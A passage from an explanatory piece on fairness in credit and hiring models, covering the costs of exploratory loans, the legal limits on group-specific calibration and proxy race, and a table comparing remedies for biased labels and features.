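An input that corrects for a noisy feature may also reveal who belongs to group B, and Islev and colleagues' formula implies that a model reproduces more of the label error when its inputs reveal group membership. A lender with both biases should therefore address the labels first. Exploration and calibration also depend on the labels.

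### Who pays for exploratory loans?

Exploration can harm borrowers as well as the lender. Under the scoring rule in Liu and colleagues' simulation, exploratory loans would lower the average credit score by 15 points in B's middle band and by 60 in its bottom band. Members of B would bear these losses so that the lender could learn about their group. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't require exploratory loans to be divided fairly between the groups.

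Smaller loans limit the damage. A lender could also promise not to report defaults on exploratory loans to credit bureaus, but the bureaus' data would then omit some of B's defaults. This would create a new label bias, this time in B's favour, that could mislead the next lender.

Other lenders can see a repaid loan in the borrower's credit file, so they benefit from what the first lender paid to find out. Each lender therefore has a reason to leave exploration to others, which is an argument for a public guarantee on exploratory loans.

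### May chance decide who gets a loan or a job?

Lee and colleagues raise several objections to random decisions. Two people with identical files can get different answers, which might break European non-discrimination law. US fair-lending reviews have traditionally examined a model's inputs, which explain little about a decision that depended on chance. Customers may object too, since how fair people think a lottery is depends partly on how familiar it is to them. Lee and colleagues also note that random policies overtook fixed ones only at the 50th step in Kilbertus and colleagues' work. A bank that updates its model every quarter would take more than 12 years to reach that step.

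A lender can approve everyone above its cut-off and a random selection of applicants below it, so that nobody loses a loan the model would have granted. This works only if the lender has money for the extra loans. With a fixed budget or a fixed number of vacancies, each exploratory choice displaces someone with a higher estimate.

Exploration doesn't have to be random. Kilbertus and colleagues point out that a lender could approve every $n$-th applicant by a fixed rule, and the exploring model in Li and colleagues' hiring study selected people with unusual profiles. Selecting unusual profiles may be easier to explain to an applicant, but it doesn't give everyone a known chance of selection, so the firm can't reweight the results as it could with random exploration. Random bail decisions would be hard to defend, but a court can learn from existing differences between judges instead.

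### Are group-specific rules lawful?

Group-specific calibration gives people with the same recorded score different estimates if they belong to different groups. This may be more accurate, but it can still be unlawful. In the United States, the Civil Rights Act of 1991 bars employers from adjusting scores on employment-related tests, or using different cut-offs, by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to discriminate by race or sex in any part of a credit transaction, so a separate calibration for each race would invite a legal challenge.

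American consumer lenders also generally may not ask applicants their race unless the loan is a mortgage. They can guess it from names and addresses, but *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026) shows that wrong guesses can shrink the measured differences between groups. If B's scores are 20 points too low and a fifth of the people in each guessed group belong to the other one, the lender would measure a shift of only 12 points. Adding 12 points to everyone it guessed was in B would then correct some members of B too little, miss others entirely and raise the scores of some members of A.

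In 2011 the EU Court of Justice struck down an exemption that had let insurers charge men and women different premiums based on accurate statistics. EU equality directives let member states adopt measures to make up for past disadvantage, but a bank's private calibration doesn't obviously qualify. The AI Act's new Article 4a permits the use of sensitive data to detect and correct bias, but this doesn't by itself authorize different cut-offs for different groups.

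It is less clear whether methods that use group membership only in training are legal. Jiang and Nachum cite a legal argument that changing labels could amount to training on falsified data, and they present reweighting as safer because it leaves every label unchanged. But the weights still depend on group membership, and a court may not see much difference. The remedies with the least legal risk improve the data in the same way for everyone, for example by measuring all applicants' incomes more accurately, correcting clerks' mistakes or choosing a better outcome to predict.

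In the last column of the table, the lender's records are correct and applicants from B repay less often. In the other columns, the groups are equally creditworthy.

| Remedy | Old labels wrong, new ones right | Old and new labels wrong | Feature shifted by a constant | Information lost from a feature | Real difference between groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploration, bounded or not | Works, given enough loans | Fails | Works if the lender was misreading the shift | Fails | Measures it correctly |
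| Reweighting B's labels | Works roughly, if the groups are equal | Works roughly, if the groups are equal | Not designed for it | Not designed for it | Overrates B |
| Equal true positive rates | Works if errors fall evenly and B is small enough | Same | Works if the labels are right | Equalises the rates, but the lender still can't tell applicants apart | Equalises the rates at some cost in accuracy |
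| Better outcome measure | Works | Works | No effect | No effect | Shows that it is real |
| Group-specific calibration | Repeats the label error | Repeats the label error | Works | Fails | Measures it correctly |
| Re-measuring features for everyone | No effect | No effect | Works | Works | No effect |
| Extra, less biased input | Can do harm | Can do harm | Helps | Helps if its errors are unrelated | May help to explain it |
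| Hiding group membership | Spreads the error over both groups | Spreads the error over both groups | Does harm | No gain | Hides it |
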